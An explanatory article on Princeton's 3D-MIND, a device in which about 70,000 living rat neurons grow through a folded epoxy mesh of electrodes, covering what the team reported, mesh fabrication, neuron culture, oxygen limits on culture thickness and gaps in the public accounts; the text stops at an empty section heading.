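# 3D-MIND: Princeton's three-dimensional device that recognizes patterns with living neurons

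## What the Princeton team built and reported

3D-MIND is an experimental device in which living neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, grow through a flexible mesh of wires and electrodes. The name is short for three-dimensional micro-instrumented neural network device. Three engineers at Princeton University, Kumar Mritunjay, James Sturm and Tian-Ming Fu, described it in the journal *Nature Electronics* on 23 April 2026. The device contains about 70,000 neurons, which the team followed for more than six months.

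During that time the researchers tried ways of strengthening and weakening the connections between neurons, and they eventually trained an algorithm to recognize patterns of electrical pulses. According to Princeton University's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing*, the system told apart pairs of spatial patterns in one test and a set of temporal patterns in another. Spatial patterns differ in where the pulses arrive, and temporal patterns differ in when they arrive. The public accounts do not describe the actual patterns, so the examples here are invented. Pulses at electrodes 1 and 2 form a different spatial pattern from pulses at electrodes 3 and 4. Two pulses 20 milliseconds apart at a single electrode form a different temporal pattern from two pulses 100 milliseconds apart.

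An ordinary computer could easily identify the input from the pulses themselves. The Princeton algorithm had to identify it from the neurons' activity after the pulses reached them, so the test measured whether living neurons respond differently enough to different inputs for a program to tell those inputs apart.

### Neurons, cultures and organoids

When a neuron's inputs push it past a threshold, the voltage across its outer membrane jumps and falls back within a few milliseconds. This electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the cell's output fiber to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker for long periods, a property called plasticity.

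An electrode is a metal contact. If it sits close enough to a neuron, it picks up a faint trace of each spike through the surrounding fluid. A small current through the electrode can also make nearby neurons fire. Neither use requires piercing the cell, so the same electrode can record from and stimulate the same patch of tissue for a long time.

Neurons taken from an animal's brain or derived from stem cells can live for months in a dish of nutrient fluid. Cells kept this way are called a culture. The simplest kind is flat, or 2D, with the cells spread in a thin layer over glass or plastic. In a 3D culture the cells fill a volume, so they can connect up and down as well as sideways.

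Many 3D cultures are organoids, small clusters that form when stem cells divide, specialize and arrange themselves into something that partly resembles an organ. Brain organoids, which the press likes to call "mini brains", are often about a millimeter across. According to the review *Recent Advances in Microelectrode Array Interfaces for Organoids*, they come closer than flat cultures to the human brain's maturity and mix of cell types. For 3D-MIND, the Princeton team put neurons onto a scaffold of its own design instead of using an organoid, so that the engineers could choose where the electrodes and open spaces would be.

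### Why the position of the electrodes matters

In a flat culture, every cell lies close to the floor of the dish, so a grid of electrodes in that floor, called a microelectrode array, can reach any part of the network. In a three-dimensional culture, some cells lie farther from the electrodes, and the electrical field around a firing neuron fades steeply with distance. A flat array therefore detects only the outermost cell layer of an organoid, according to the review *Microfluidic engineering for organoid formation, cultivation, and sensing*.

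As a rough illustration of the loss, if 64,000 cells were packed into a cube, 40 to a side, the bottom layer would hold 1,600 of them, or 2.5%. Electrodes on all six faces would reach more, but the cube's entire outer layer would still hold only 9,128 cells, about 14%. These percentages are not estimates for real cultures, which are not cubes, and a good electrode may reach past the first layer. But the outer layer's share of the cells does shrink as a cluster grows.

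Recording around a cluster is still very useful. Northwestern University's *Living 'Mini Brains' Meet Next-Generation Bioelectronics* (2026) describes a soft mesh that pops up from a flat sheet and closes around an organoid. One version had 240 electrodes and covered 91% of the surface. With only eight or 32 electrodes, the researchers captured scattered local signals, but with all 240 they could see synchronized waves crossing the entire organoid. So surface recording may be enough for studying rhythms that spread through the whole tissue, but it is less useful for finding out which cells deep inside drive which others.

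Recording from inside the tissue improves the signal, at least where researchers have directly compared it with recording from the surface. *Enhanced electrophysiological recordings in acute brain slices, spheroids, and organoids* describes an array of tiny needles that reach into the tissue. In slices of two brain regions, the hippocampus and cerebellum, the needles worked better than a flat array for both recording and stimulation.

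Princeton University contrasts 3D-MIND with past attempts to compute with brain cells, which used either flat cultures or 3D clusters "probed and monitored from outside". Such attempts include a 2022 experiment by Kagan and colleagues in which flat cultures learned through feedback, and a 2023 experiment in which Cai and colleagues used organoids to decode Japanese vowels, both listed in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025).

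But the comparison is with other computing systems, and other groups had recorded from within 3D neural tissue years before Princeton did. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of electrode arrays, describes flexible probes that stood upright in a gel full of human neurons and recorded from them over 45 days. It also covers "cyborg organoids", which grow with a stretchable electronic mesh inside them. *Brain-on-a-chip*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, describes an array whose 80 electrodes, spread over ten upright probes, span the full height of a 3D culture.

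The combination of long-term recording at several depths and stimulation through the same electrodes looks more distinctive. The review *Three-dimensional microelectrode arrays for in vitro neuronal network models* points out that mesh electrodes often lie in a single plane even when tissue grows around them, so researchers cannot separate activity at different depths. The Princeton abstract, as printed in Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing*, reports spikes from "multiple planes" over six months. The team also used the electrodes for long-term stimulation to alter the network before using it to recognize patterns.

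### The people, the money and the question of motive

Mritunjay, the paper's first author, is a postdoctoral researcher in electrical and computer engineering and was a graduate student during most of the work. Sturm and Fu, the senior authors, are professors in the same department, and Fu also belongs to the university's Omenn-Darling Bioengineering Institute. The team made the device at the Princeton Materials Institute. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Build a Living AI Device Using Real Brain Cells* (2026) has the fullest list of funders: the Princeton Alliance for Collaborative Research and Innovation, the Princeton Catalysis Initiative, innovation grants from the engineering school, and start-up funds from the department and the bioengineering institute.

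Most of the press coverage appeared in May 2026, and outlets picked up the story again toward the end of the year. In early December, the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 ran *Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (2026), which drew on the website ScienceDaily. Much of this coverage reprints or paraphrases Princeton's announcement, so a detail that appears in a dozen outlets may have only one source.

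Accounts of how the project began differ slightly. Princeton University presents it as a neuroscience project whose makers later realized that it could bear on AI's energy consumption, but Fu told the news site Tech Xplore that "This work started with a growing challenge in modern AI". (Lifeboat Foundation's *3D-MIND* reproduces the opening of that interview.) Perhaps Fu meant the computing experiments and the university meant the device. The abstract fits the university's version somewhat better. Most of what it reports is useful for neuroscience, including long recordings, changing maps of connections, and responses to drugs. It mentions brain-inspired computing at the start and returns to computing only in the last sentence.

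Much of the coverage nevertheless led with the energy argument, usually citing Fu's remark that the brain uses about a millionth of the power of AI systems on similar tasks. That figure compares brains with AI and was not measured on 3D-MIND.

### The network, the electronics and the algorithm

Some news descriptions of 3D-MIND don't distinguish between parts that have quite different functions. SciTechDaily called it a "Living AI Device" in its headline. Tom's Hardware titled its article *New 3D device computes using living brain cells*, and by December bdnews24 was describing Princeton as building "a computer using tens of thousands of living brain cells".

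The living network consists of the neurons and their synapses. Pulses trigger activity that spreads from cell to cell, and the shape of the response depends on how the cells connect. The electronics, which include the mesh and whatever equipment drives it from outside the dish, deliver the pulses and record the resulting spikes. The algorithm is a program that takes the recorded activity and produces the answer, "pattern A" or "pattern B". The abstract calls the living part a "reservoir neural network", a term from reservoir computing, in which engineers train only a simple program to interpret a complicated network's responses to inputs, not the network itself.

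The word "trained" adds to the confusion because it refers to two procedures here. The researchers trained the living network by stimulating it over long periods to change the strength of its connections. They also trained the algorithm, which in ordinary machine learning means adjusting a program's numbers until its answers match known examples. A question-and-answer passage that Neuroscience News added to the announcement mentions both procedures, then compares the algorithm to a computer reading data from a hard drive. But an algorithm of this kind has to learn from examples what the spikes stand for, whereas the format of data on a hard drive is already specified. The algorithm may therefore account for some of the final performance.

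The choice of input also matters a great deal. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), at the company Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, used cultured human neurons to steer an agent through a simple simulated grid toward the source of an odor-like signal. They tried about 1,300 combinations of settings for the interface between computer and cells, over more than 4,000 hours of interaction. Only twelve, under 1%, produced consistent learning. The search was mostly over ways of presenting information to the neurons, so when such a system succeeds, part of the credit goes to the people who found a signal the tissue could use.

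So a correct answer from 3D-MIND does not by itself reveal how much the neurons contributed to it.

### What is publicly known about the device

The public accounts give few numbers, and some leave out basic facts. Princeton's announcement, for example, does not name the species the neurons came from. In a blog post, *Artificial Brains Being Developed From Living Cells*, Kirhat (2026) reports that the cells came from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and that the team had not yet tried human neurons. A blog post is a weak source for this, but nothing in the other accounts contradicts it.

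| Feature | What the public accounts give |
|---|---|
| Neurons | About 70,000 |
| Source of the cells | Rat hippocampus, according to Kirhat |
| Electrodes | "Dozens"; no exact count |
| Arrangement | Electrodes in "multiple planes"; no total number of layers |
| Mesh | Metal wires and electrodes with a thin epoxy coating; no thickness |
| Duration | Six months or more |
| Number of cultures | Not given |
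| Spatial test | Pairs of patterns; no number of pairs |
| Temporal test | Distinct patterns; no number of patterns |
| Result | "Correctly distinguished"; no accuracy or number of trials |
| Energy use of the device | Not given |

The "dozens" of electrodes are few compared with 70,000 neurons. If there were 70, to use an illustrative figure, there would be one for every thousand neurons. The electrodes therefore sample the network, and most of its neurons probably go unrecorded. It also matters whether most of the cultures lasted six months or only one exceptional culture did.

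The missing accuracy figure is the most awkward gap. Guessing between two equally common patterns would be right half the time, so 60% accuracy would be a much weaker result than 100%, yet "correctly distinguished" could describe either. Reports on similar work have been more specific. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that human brain organoids processing touch signals from Braille characters reached up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined them. The public record on 3D-MIND supports the claim that the device worked on a small set of patterns, but doesn't show how well.

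Building such a device requires a mesh soft and open enough for neurons to grow through, and a way to keep those neurons alive for months. The researchers must record spikes, work out which sites are active together, change the connections by stimulation, and train a program to read the result. They must then check that the neurons are recognizing the patterns, and measure the energy the whole system uses.

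## Building electronics that neurons can grow through

The materials used in electronics are much stiffer than brain tissue. Young's modulus measures how strongly a material resists stretching, and the review *Multi‐Channel Neural Interface for Neural Recording and Neuromodulation* gives a range of 0.1 to 10 kilopascals for brain tissue. *Advancing the interfacing performances of chronically implantable neural probes* (Perna, Angotzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a few gigapascals for epoxies and similar plastics, and hundreds of gigapascals for silicon and metals. Silicon is therefore at least ten million times stiffer than brain tissue.

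The mismatch damages a living brain because the tissue is always moving. In rats, breathing shifts the surface of the brain by 10 to 30 micrometers, and each heartbeat shifts it by 2 to 4. A stiff probe anchored to the skull stays still, so the tissue rubs against it. Support cells called astrocytes and microglia gather around the probe and form a scar, and nearby neurons may die. The electrode can end up too far from any living neuron to pick up its spikes.

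Softness should matter less for 3D-MIND than for an implant, because a culture in a dish isn't moved by a heartbeat and doesn't have to heal from a needle's insertion. Most measurements of the benefits of softness come from implants. Softness probably still matters somewhat in a culture, though. In one experiment that Perna and colleagues describe, researchers subjected a 3D culture of brain cells to movements as large as those in a real brain, and the astrocytes grew significantly larger. A culture also moves as its cells spread and pull on one another, and a rigid scaffold could tear loose from them.

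### Why thickness matters so much

Even a stiff material bends easily if it is thin enough. For a flat strip, the bending stiffness is

E · w · t³ / 12

where E is the Young's modulus of the material, w is the width of the strip and t is its thickness. When a strip bends, its outer face stretches and its inner face gets shorter. A thicker strip has more material to deform, and that material lies farther from the middle, where it has to deform more and has more leverage. This is why the thickness enters as a cube. A film 1 micrometer thick bends 1,000 times more easily than a film of the same material 10 micrometers thick, since 10³ is 1,000. Replacing silicon with epoxy at the same thickness would gain only a factor of about a hundred.

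Longer strips are also easier to bend. The force needed to push a strip's free end sideways by a given distance is proportional to the bending stiffness divided by the cube of the length, so a strip twice as long needs an eighth of the force.

A thin enough film of epoxy can bend as easily as a slice of brain. Suppose, for illustration, that epoxy has a modulus of 2 gigapascals and brain tissue a modulus of 1 kilopascal, which makes epoxy 2 million times stiffer as a material. A slice of brain 150 micrometers thick is 150 times thicker than a 1-micrometer epoxy film. Because bending stiffness increases with the cube of thickness, that difference alone would make the slice about 3.4 million times harder to bend. Overall, the film would bend slightly more easily than the slice.

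Rivnay, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Next-generation probes, particles, and proteins for neural interfacing*, compare the effect to steel wool, which gives way when pressed even though it is made of steel.

Thinning a film helps much less with stretching than with bending. Resistance to stretching is E · w · t, so a film a tenth as thick stretches only ten times more easily, and a thin epoxy film is still far harder to stretch than tissue. This may explain why polyimide, a common flexible plastic, had no substantial advantage over silicon when the force acted along the length of the probe in computer models reviewed by Perna and colleagues.

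The experimental evidence mostly supports the emphasis on bending. A meta-analysis of nine implant studies found that the severity of the immune response was highly correlated with a probe's bending stiffness, but not with its material or cross-section taken separately. In another study, several polymer probes all provoked less of a reaction than silicon probes, but they didn't differ consistently from one another, even though their moduli spanned several orders of magnitude. Past a certain point, then, using a softer plastic may do little to reduce the reaction further.

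### What the holes are for

Cutting holes in a film lowers its stiffness further, because it removes width. If the remaining ribs take up a fifth of the original width, the film resists bending along those ribs roughly a fifth as much. Designers can also angle the ribs to make a mesh stiffer in one direction than in the other.

A mesh also fits curved surfaces better. Paper wraps neatly around a can but crumples on a ball, because it would have to stretch or shrink in places to cover the ball. In a mesh, the ribs can twist and the openings can change shape, so the mesh can follow a bump without any rib stretching much.

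In a device inside a culture, though, the holes mainly serve a biological purpose. A solid film would divide the culture in two, so neurons couldn't send fibers across it and nutrients would have to go around the edge. *Recent Progress on Non-Conventional Microfabricated Probes for the Chronic Recording* notes that neural cells, nutrients and signaling molecules can all pass through the open spaces of a mesh.

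An open structure seems to help even when the material is stiff. One group implanted solid silicon probes and silicon lattices with the same outline, so that both made the same wound. The lattices caused less neuron loss and less persistent inflammation. Perna and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lattices having less surface area and letting inflammatory molecules, which collect around a solid object, escape more easily.

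### Mesh electronics before 3D-MIND

Much of this approach comes from Charles Lieber's laboratory at Harvard University, where Fu worked before moving to Princeton. In 2015 Liu and colleagues there introduced an injectable mesh, a sheet about a centimeter across made of metal wires inside thin polymer ribs. The researchers rolled it up, drew it into a glass needle and pushed it out into tissue, where it unrolled. The narrowest needle that worked had an inner diameter of 95 micrometers, according to *Multi‐Functional Adaptive Interfaces for Next‐Generation Wearable and Implantable Bioelectronics*. More than 90% of the electronic components survived injection, according to the abstract on the mechanics forum iMechanica. The mesh was about as flexible as a 150-micrometer slice of brain. The rough calculation above gives the same flexibility for a solid film of epoxy.

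Another mesh from that period, by Xie and colleagues, rolled itself into a tube because of stresses built into its ribs. About 80% of its area was open. *Technological Challenges in the Development of Optogenetic Closed-Loop Therapy Approaches in Epilepsy* describes normal neuron density within 50 micrometers of the probe five weeks after surgery, with cells and nerve fibers filling the space inside. However, Rivnay and colleagues point out that the core of the tube had fewer neurons than the tissue outside it, and a stronger reaction from astrocytes.

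Fu showed how long such a mesh could keep working. In *Stable long-term chronic brain mapping at the single-neuron level*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2016) recorded from mouse brains for at least eight months without moving the probe, and the shapes of the signals suggested that they were following the same neurons throughout. *Highly scalable multichannel mesh electronics for stable chronic brain electrophysiology*, which shares authors with that paper, reports raising the number of channels to 128 and recording from rodents for four months. Fu and colleagues also found that neurons kept their natural distribution around a mesh for months to a year, whereas a solid, flat polymer probe drew a substantial build-up of astrocytes and microglia, according to *Bioinspired flexible electronics for seamless neural interfacing and chronic recording*.

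In *Bioinspired neuron-like electronics*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), including Fu, then shrank the parts to resemble neurons. Each electrode was about the size of a neuron's cell body, or soma, and each wire was about as wide as one of its fibers. The ribs were 4 micrometers wide in the larger of two designs and 1 micrometer wide in the smaller, and about 0.9 micrometers thick in both. The team calculated that a rib was about as flexible as an axon, a neuron's long output fiber, and 5 to 20 times less stiff than the most flexible earlier probes. In the brain, the device filled 0.07% to 0.3% of the volume it spanned.

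The tissue hardly reacted to the mesh. Two days after implantation, the density of neurons inside it was 91% of the normal level, and from two weeks on it was 100%. Astrocytes were 7% above normal at first and 2% above later. All 16 electrodes in one mouse recorded spikes for 90 days with no sign of losing a neuron, and two more mice gave consistent results.

In the weeks after implantation, newborn neurons migrated along the ribs. A control mesh with features 20 micrometers wide attracted only about a third as many. So when growing a culture, the width of the ribs may affect whether young cells use a scaffold as a path, apart from how easily it bends. The public accounts of 3D-MIND do not give the width of its ribs.

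Later meshes have lasted even longer. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Researchers Record Long-Term Electrical Activity in a Single Brain Cell* describes one that researchers implanted already unfolded. Over a year in mice, it did not drift, and the team saw no immune response or loss of neurons.

Injecting a mesh by syringe causes more bleeding and tissue damage than some other methods. The sensors may not end up exactly where the designer wanted them, and someone has to connect the wires after the mesh is in place. A culture avoids these problems because the cells can grow around a mesh that is already there. Tissue engineers had already worked in this order, using meshes that *Electrophysiology Read-Out Tools for Brain-on-Chip Biotechnology* compares to fishnets.

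### Making the film

Princeton's announcement does not explain how the epoxy-coated mesh was made. A photograph on Princeton's website shows gold electrodes around a round reservoir on a clear plastic chip. In 2019, Yang and colleagues published every step for making their neuron-like electronics, which also consisted of metal inside a thin epoxy. Their method is a reasonable guide to making such a mesh, although the dimensions and metals in 3D-MIND may differ.

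The researchers coated a silicon wafer with 100 nanometers of nickel, which they would later dissolve to free the device. Over the nickel they spread about 420 nanometers of SU-8, an epoxy that hardens where light strikes it. They shone light through a patterned mask to harden the ribs, then washed away the unhardened epoxy. Manufacturers also use this technique, called photolithography, to pattern computer chips.

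To make the wires, the researchers covered the wafer with a different light-sensitive coating and opened narrow channels in it along the ribs. They deposited 3 nanometers of chromium and 100 nanometers of gold over the whole surface, then dissolved the coating. This removed the metal on top of the coating and left the wires in the channels. They repeated the procedure with platinum to make the electrodes.

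A second layer of SU-8 epoxy then sealed and insulated the wires but left the platinum bare, so the device can exchange signals with cells only where the platinum is exposed. An hour at 190 to 195 °C effectively merged the upper and lower layers into one piece of plastic, with no seam for water to enter. An acid bath then dissolved the nickel in 60 to 90 minutes, and the mesh floated free. The team soaked it for a day in poly-D-lysine, which helps cells stick to surfaces.

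Sandwiching the gold between two similar layers of epoxy also makes it less likely to crack. When a strip bends, a plane near its middle neither stretches nor shortens, so metal close to that plane undergoes little strain.

### From a flat sheet to a 3D stack

Photolithography works on flat surfaces, so everything it produces starts out flat. In *3D Neural Probes Open New Frontiers in Brain Science and Therapy*, Mayor (2025) calls the result a "dimensional mismatch" between two-dimensional probes and the brain's three-dimensional networks.

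According to a Kirhat blog post, the Princeton team took inspiration from origami, making the device flat and then folding it into layers. Electronics For You's *Flexible Bioelectronics Advance Brain Computing* reproduces a figure caption from the Princeton laboratory that refers to "two of the layers of the 3D assembled device" in the culture. The caption could describe either a folded sheet or a stack of separate sheets, so the blog post is still the only source for the folding.

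Folding would make sense, however, because the wires can run from one layer to the next across the crease, and the original pattern fixes the position of every electrode. Separate sheets each need their own connection to the outside, and someone has to line them up.

A folded mesh is weakest at the crease, where bending stretches the film. When a film of thickness t bends around a curve of radius R, its outer face stretches by a fraction of about t/(2R). For example, a 1-micrometer film folded around a radius of 50 micrometers would stretch by about 1%. A 10-micrometer film in the same fold would stretch by about 10% and be far more likely to break a wire. So making a mesh thin, which makes it gentler on cells, also makes it possible to fold.

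Other groups have made flat electronics three-dimensional in different ways. Researchers at the Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany cut flexible probes in the style of kirigami, the Japanese art of cutting and folding paper, and fold them by hand in a mold under a microscope. The parts that carry the electrodes are only 50 micrometers wide, according to Advanced Science News' *Kirigami-inspired neural probes are a cut above*. The array in Neuroscience News' *Pop-up Electrode Device Could Help With 3D Mapping of the Brain* has four flexible shanks that enter the tissue and a set of electrodes that rests on its surface. Hand folding works for a few research devices, but it would seriously limit the production of hundreds of identical ones.

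Kirhat also writes that the team embedded "precisely enough electronic sensors to match the soma of a neuron". This probably means that each sensor is about the size of a soma, as in the neuron-like electronics. The literal wording suggests one sensor for every cell body, which is impossible with dozens of electrodes and 70,000 neurons.

### Flat arrays, wraps and internal meshes

A mesh inside the culture competes with two simpler arrangements.

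| Arrangement | What it reaches | What it misses | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat array under the culture | The cells nearest the floor of the dish | Activity higher up | Works with almost any culture |
| Framework around an organoid | Nearly the whole surface and the tissue just below it | The center of a large organoid | Has to fit the organoid's size and shape |
| Mesh inside the culture | Chosen points at several depths | Cells between widely spaced electrodes | Has to be there before the cells grow, and stays where it is |

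The framework that Northwestern University announced in February 2026 is probably the strongest case for recording from outside the organoid. It is porous, so nutrients can still reach the tissue. City University of Hong Kong's *Full-coverage 3D Neural Interface Unlocks Whole-organoid Mapping of Human Brain Activity* (2026) adds that the organoids are about a millimeter across, each electrode can be addressed separately, and the resolution is finer than 100 micrometers. A sphere 1 millimeter in diameter has a surface of 3.1 square millimeters, and spreading the framework's 240 electrodes over 91% of it puts them roughly 110 micrometers apart. This is consistent with the reported resolution, since the electrodes would be closer together on a slightly smaller organoid.

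How much such a wrap misses depends on the size of the organoid. According to Perna and colleagues, electrodes in the brain lose a neuron's spikes at a distance of about 140 to 150 micrometers. Surface electrodes that picked up everything to a depth of 150 micrometers would cover about 66% of the volume of a sphere 1 millimeter across, but only 39% of one 2 millimeters across. These are best cases, which assume that the electrodes cover the whole surface with no gaps between them. Even so, a good wrap around a small organoid may miss less than one would expect from a device that records from outside.

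City University says the framework far outperforms "all existing 3D interfaces". That is plausible for surface coverage, but the framework has no electrodes at the center, where a mesh can have them. An internal electrode is also surrounded by tissue, while a surface electrode has tissue on only one side.

However, 3D-MIND has only dozens of electrodes spread through its volume, so it may well sample the culture more thinly than the Northwestern framework samples an organoid's surface. The public accounts give neither the size of the Princeton culture nor the distance between electrodes, so readers can't work out from them what share of the neurons is within range. Researchers can also put the Northwestern framework around an organoid that already exists, including one grown from a patient's cells. An internal mesh shapes the culture from the start, which suits engineers who want to design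 a network but is less convenient for studying how tissue organizes itself.

### Broken wires and failing insulation

A thin mesh has thin wires, some of which may fail over six months in warm, salty fluid. A failed channel can look like a change in the neurons, so researchers need a way to tell the two apart.

The usual way to check a channel is to measure its impedance, which is how strongly the electrode and its wire oppose an alternating current. A broken wire raises the impedance sharply, and the channel records only noise. *Months-long tracking of neuronal ensembles spanning multiple brain areas* identified broken channels by their impedance at 1,000 cycles per second. Its average impedance for one 256-channel array covers only 243 channels, which suggests that about 5% were faulty before the array was implanted. If a channel goes quiet while its impedance stays normal, the wire is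 probably intact and the nearby cells have died, moved or stopped firing.

Failing insulation is harder to notice because the channel keeps producing signals. Poor adhesion, defects or mechanical stress can crack the polymer or peel it away from the metal, and water that seeps in speeds up the peeling. Current then leaks between a wire and the surrounding fluid, or from one wire to another. Rivnay and colleagues call the second effect cross-talk between recording sites. During stimulation, such a leak could send current to the wrong part of the culture.

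Cross-talk is a particular problem for a device that maps connections, since two leaking wires can make two groups of neurons look perfectly synchronized. Timing can help distinguish a leak from a real connection, because a signal takes time to pass from one neuron to another, while a leak shows up on both channels at once. Simultaneous spikes can also occur without a fault. Yang and colleagues found three neighboring electrodes that all picked up the same neuron, and they used the overlap to locate it. Simultaneous spikes are more suspicious when they are identical and come from electrodes that lie far apart in the tissue but have wires running side by side.

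A direct test is to measure the impedance between neighboring wires. Yang and colleagues did this with the mesh in salt water, at the frequencies where spikes carry most of their signal, and found very little cross-talk. They also calculated that the stresses in their implanted ribs were well below the level at which SU-8 wears out from repeated bending. That is encouraging for a mesh of similar design, but their ribs did not have to withstand folding. The public accounts of 3D-MIND don't include impedance measurements or the number of electrodes that still worked after six months.

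## Growing the neurons and keeping them alive

Mature neurons don't divide, so a laboratory has to either take neurons from an animal or make new ones from cells that still divide. The rat neurons in 3D-MIND came directly from the animals' brains, according to Kirhat.

### Rat neurons, human stem cells and organoids

The main advantage of neurons taken from an animal is speed. They are already neurons, so in the dish they only need to regrow their fibers and connect with one another. In *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch*, Tanveer, Patel and colleagues (2024) report that rodent neurons from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, produce complex electrical signals after 14 to 28 days. Mature activity across the whole network may take longer.

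Human neurons usually come from stem cells. Researchers can turn adult skin or blood cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any type of cell, and then use chemicals or genetic changes to turn those into neurons. In one example from Tanveer and colleagues, human cells had formed clusters of neural precursors by day 14, and some had become neurons typical of the deep cortex by day 55. At day 90, the cells showed markers of mature neurons and synapses. A six-month experiment would therefore include about five months of fairly mature activity from rat neurons, but only about three from human ones.

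Organoids have a richer mix of cells, but they mature slowly. Most resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' report *Neural organoids* (May 2026). In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, Kosik (2024) doubts that such comparisons mean much, because different genes control the timing of different parts of brain development, so a small piece of tissue may not match any single fetal age.

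All of these cultures vary. Tanveer and colleagues found that spontaneous activity differed between and within cultures. Stem cells reduce the variation somewhat because a laboratory can return to the same line, whereas each new batch of rat neurons comes from different animals. Laboratories have struggled to reproduce even the size, structure and appearance of organoids. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) lists inconsistency, immaturity and the lack of blood vessels among the field's main unsolved problems.

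Whether rat neurons are good enough depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a network that responds differently to different pulses has no obvious need for human cells. The species matters more in medicine, because drugs that work in animals often fail in people, and rat neurons can't carry a patient's genes. Mritunjay has said that systems like 3D-MIND could help researchers understand and perhaps treat neurological diseases. Versions with human cells would probably be much more useful for that.

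### From loose cells to a network

The public accounts don't give Princeton's full procedure, but the usual method for rodent neurons is well known. Researchers remove a small piece of brain, often from an embryo, and separate it into single cells. They wash and count the cells, then place them on a prepared surface at a chosen density. The separation destroys most of the original wiring, so the connections in a culture of hippocampal neurons are largely new and don't reproduce those of the hippocampus.

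Neurons need a surface to attach to. In the brain they sit in a web of proteins called the extracellular matrix, which researchers imitate with coatings. Tanveer and colleagues first apply a synthetic polymer, such as poly-D-lysine, and then a biological protein, such as laminin. They have to wash off the excess because too much coating can kill the cells. Yang and colleagues used poly-D-lysine on their neuron-like mesh.

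Neurons in a 3D culture also need support above the floor of the dish. Kirhat writes that the Princeton team covered the whole device in a thin gel containing proteins, which helped the neurons form strong connections with glial cells. Glia, which include astrocytes and microglia, supply nutrients and regulate the chemistry around neurons, and some insulate nerve fibers. They may have come with the rat neurons, since brain tissue contains glia. The public accounts don't identify the gel or give the proportion of glia.

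The culture then goes into an incubator, usually at about 37 °C and in air with about 5% carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide dissolves in the nutrient fluid and, with the bicarbonate there, keeps the acidity steady. The air also has to be humid, because if water evaporates from the fluid, the salts become more concentrated and draw water out of the cells.

The fluid supplies sugar and other nutrients, but waste builds up in it, so Tanveer and colleagues have to replace it regularly. They start with 0.6 milliliters in each well and replace 0.3 milliliters at each change. Replacing only part of the fluid disturbs the cells less and leaves behind some of the useful substances the cells have released. After about a week, the researchers switch to a different mixture that helps the cells mature.

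Each change can also let in bacteria or fungi. In a failed culture that Tanveer and colleagues photographed, no microbes were visible on the first day. By day 6, microbes were growing among the neurons, whose fibers had started to break down, and by day 14 all the neurons were dead. The researchers had also used too little coating and no antimicrobial drugs.

Small risks add up over six months. Suppose a laboratory changes the fluid twice a week and each change has a 1% chance of contaminating the culture. After 52 changes, about 40% of cultures would be lost. This is one reason for using pumps and sealed channels instead of pipettes. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such a system for delivering nutrients and removing waste in its general design for computing with living neurons. Several commercial and academic platforms, including the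 CL1 computer from Cortical Labs, aim to automate this work.

Meanwhile, each neuron grows an axon and branching fibers called dendrites, which receive signals from other cells. Synapses can form where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrites, linking the cells into a network. At first, the neurons tend to fire scattered spikes. Later they fire in bursts, which can spread across the culture once enough neurons have connected. According to Kirhat, the researchers saw neurons in 3D-MIND position themselves and connect in three dimensions throughout the structure.

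### Why cultures have to stay thin

In a living brain, nearly every cell lies close to a capillary that brings oxygen. A culture has no blood vessels, so oxygen must diffuse in from the surrounding fluid, and cells along the way use it up until, at some depth, none is left. Nutrients are depleted in the same way, but oxygen usually runs out first because so little of it dissolves in water.

For a flat layer with fluid on one side, the greatest depth that oxygen can reach is

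L = √(2 · D · C / Q)

where D measures how quickly oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface and Q is the amount that each unit of tissue consumes per second. For illustration, take D as 2 × 10⁻⁹ square meters per second, C as 0.2 moles per cubic meter and Q as 0.01 moles per cubic meter per second. Oxygen would then reach a depth of about 280 micrometers.

The depth that oxygen can reach grows with the square root of the oxygen level in the fluid, so doubling that level would increase the depth by only about 40%. Fitting four times as many neurons into the same volume would halve the depth, if each used as much oxygen as before. Neurons also use more oxygen when they are more active, so a culture that survives while quiet could run short under heavy stimulation.

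As a rule of thumb, Tanveer and colleagues give a practical limit of about 300 micrometers for both the depth of a layered culture and the radius of an organoid. In the simple model above, though, a sphere's radius could be about 1.7 times the depth of a flat layer, because oxygen enters from every side and there is less tissue near the center.

Many organoids are larger than this limit allows, and their centers die. The Nuffield Council puts the maximum size at a few millimeters. If only the outer 300 micrometers survived, an organoid 3 millimeters across would be about half dead by volume. The limit is a particular problem for electrodes placed deep inside, because the region that surface recording misses may contain no living neurons.

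3D-MIND has the same problem. Holes in the mesh let oxygen through but don't shorten the distance it must travel to reach the cells. If fluid can reach both faces, a layer could be about 600 micrometers thick, but without a published thickness, it isn't clear how close the culture is to the limit.

The limit matters more for larger devices. Suppose, for illustration, that a culture holds 50,000 neurons per cubic millimeter and is 300 micrometers thick. Then 70,000 neurons would fit in a square about 2 millimeters on a side. A thousand times as many would fit in a cube about 1.1 centimeters on a side, but most of them would suffocate. At the safe thickness of 300 micrometers, they would need a sheet nearly 7 centimeters on a side. The sheet would still have several layers of cells, but it would be more than 200 times as wide as it was thick. Signals between distant parts would have to travel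 much farther than in a compact block, and the wires would have to be longer.

Faster pumping keeps the fluid at the surface fresh but doesn't shorten the path through the tissue. Some groups put organoids on chips with tiny channels that imitate circulation. Others try to grow blood vessels, which requires more cell types and precise control of their surroundings. Transplanting an organoid into an animal gives it a blood supply, but then it is no longer a stand-alone device. A future mesh might carry fluid channels alongside its wires, though the thicker ribs would be much stiffer.

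### What six months of recording shows

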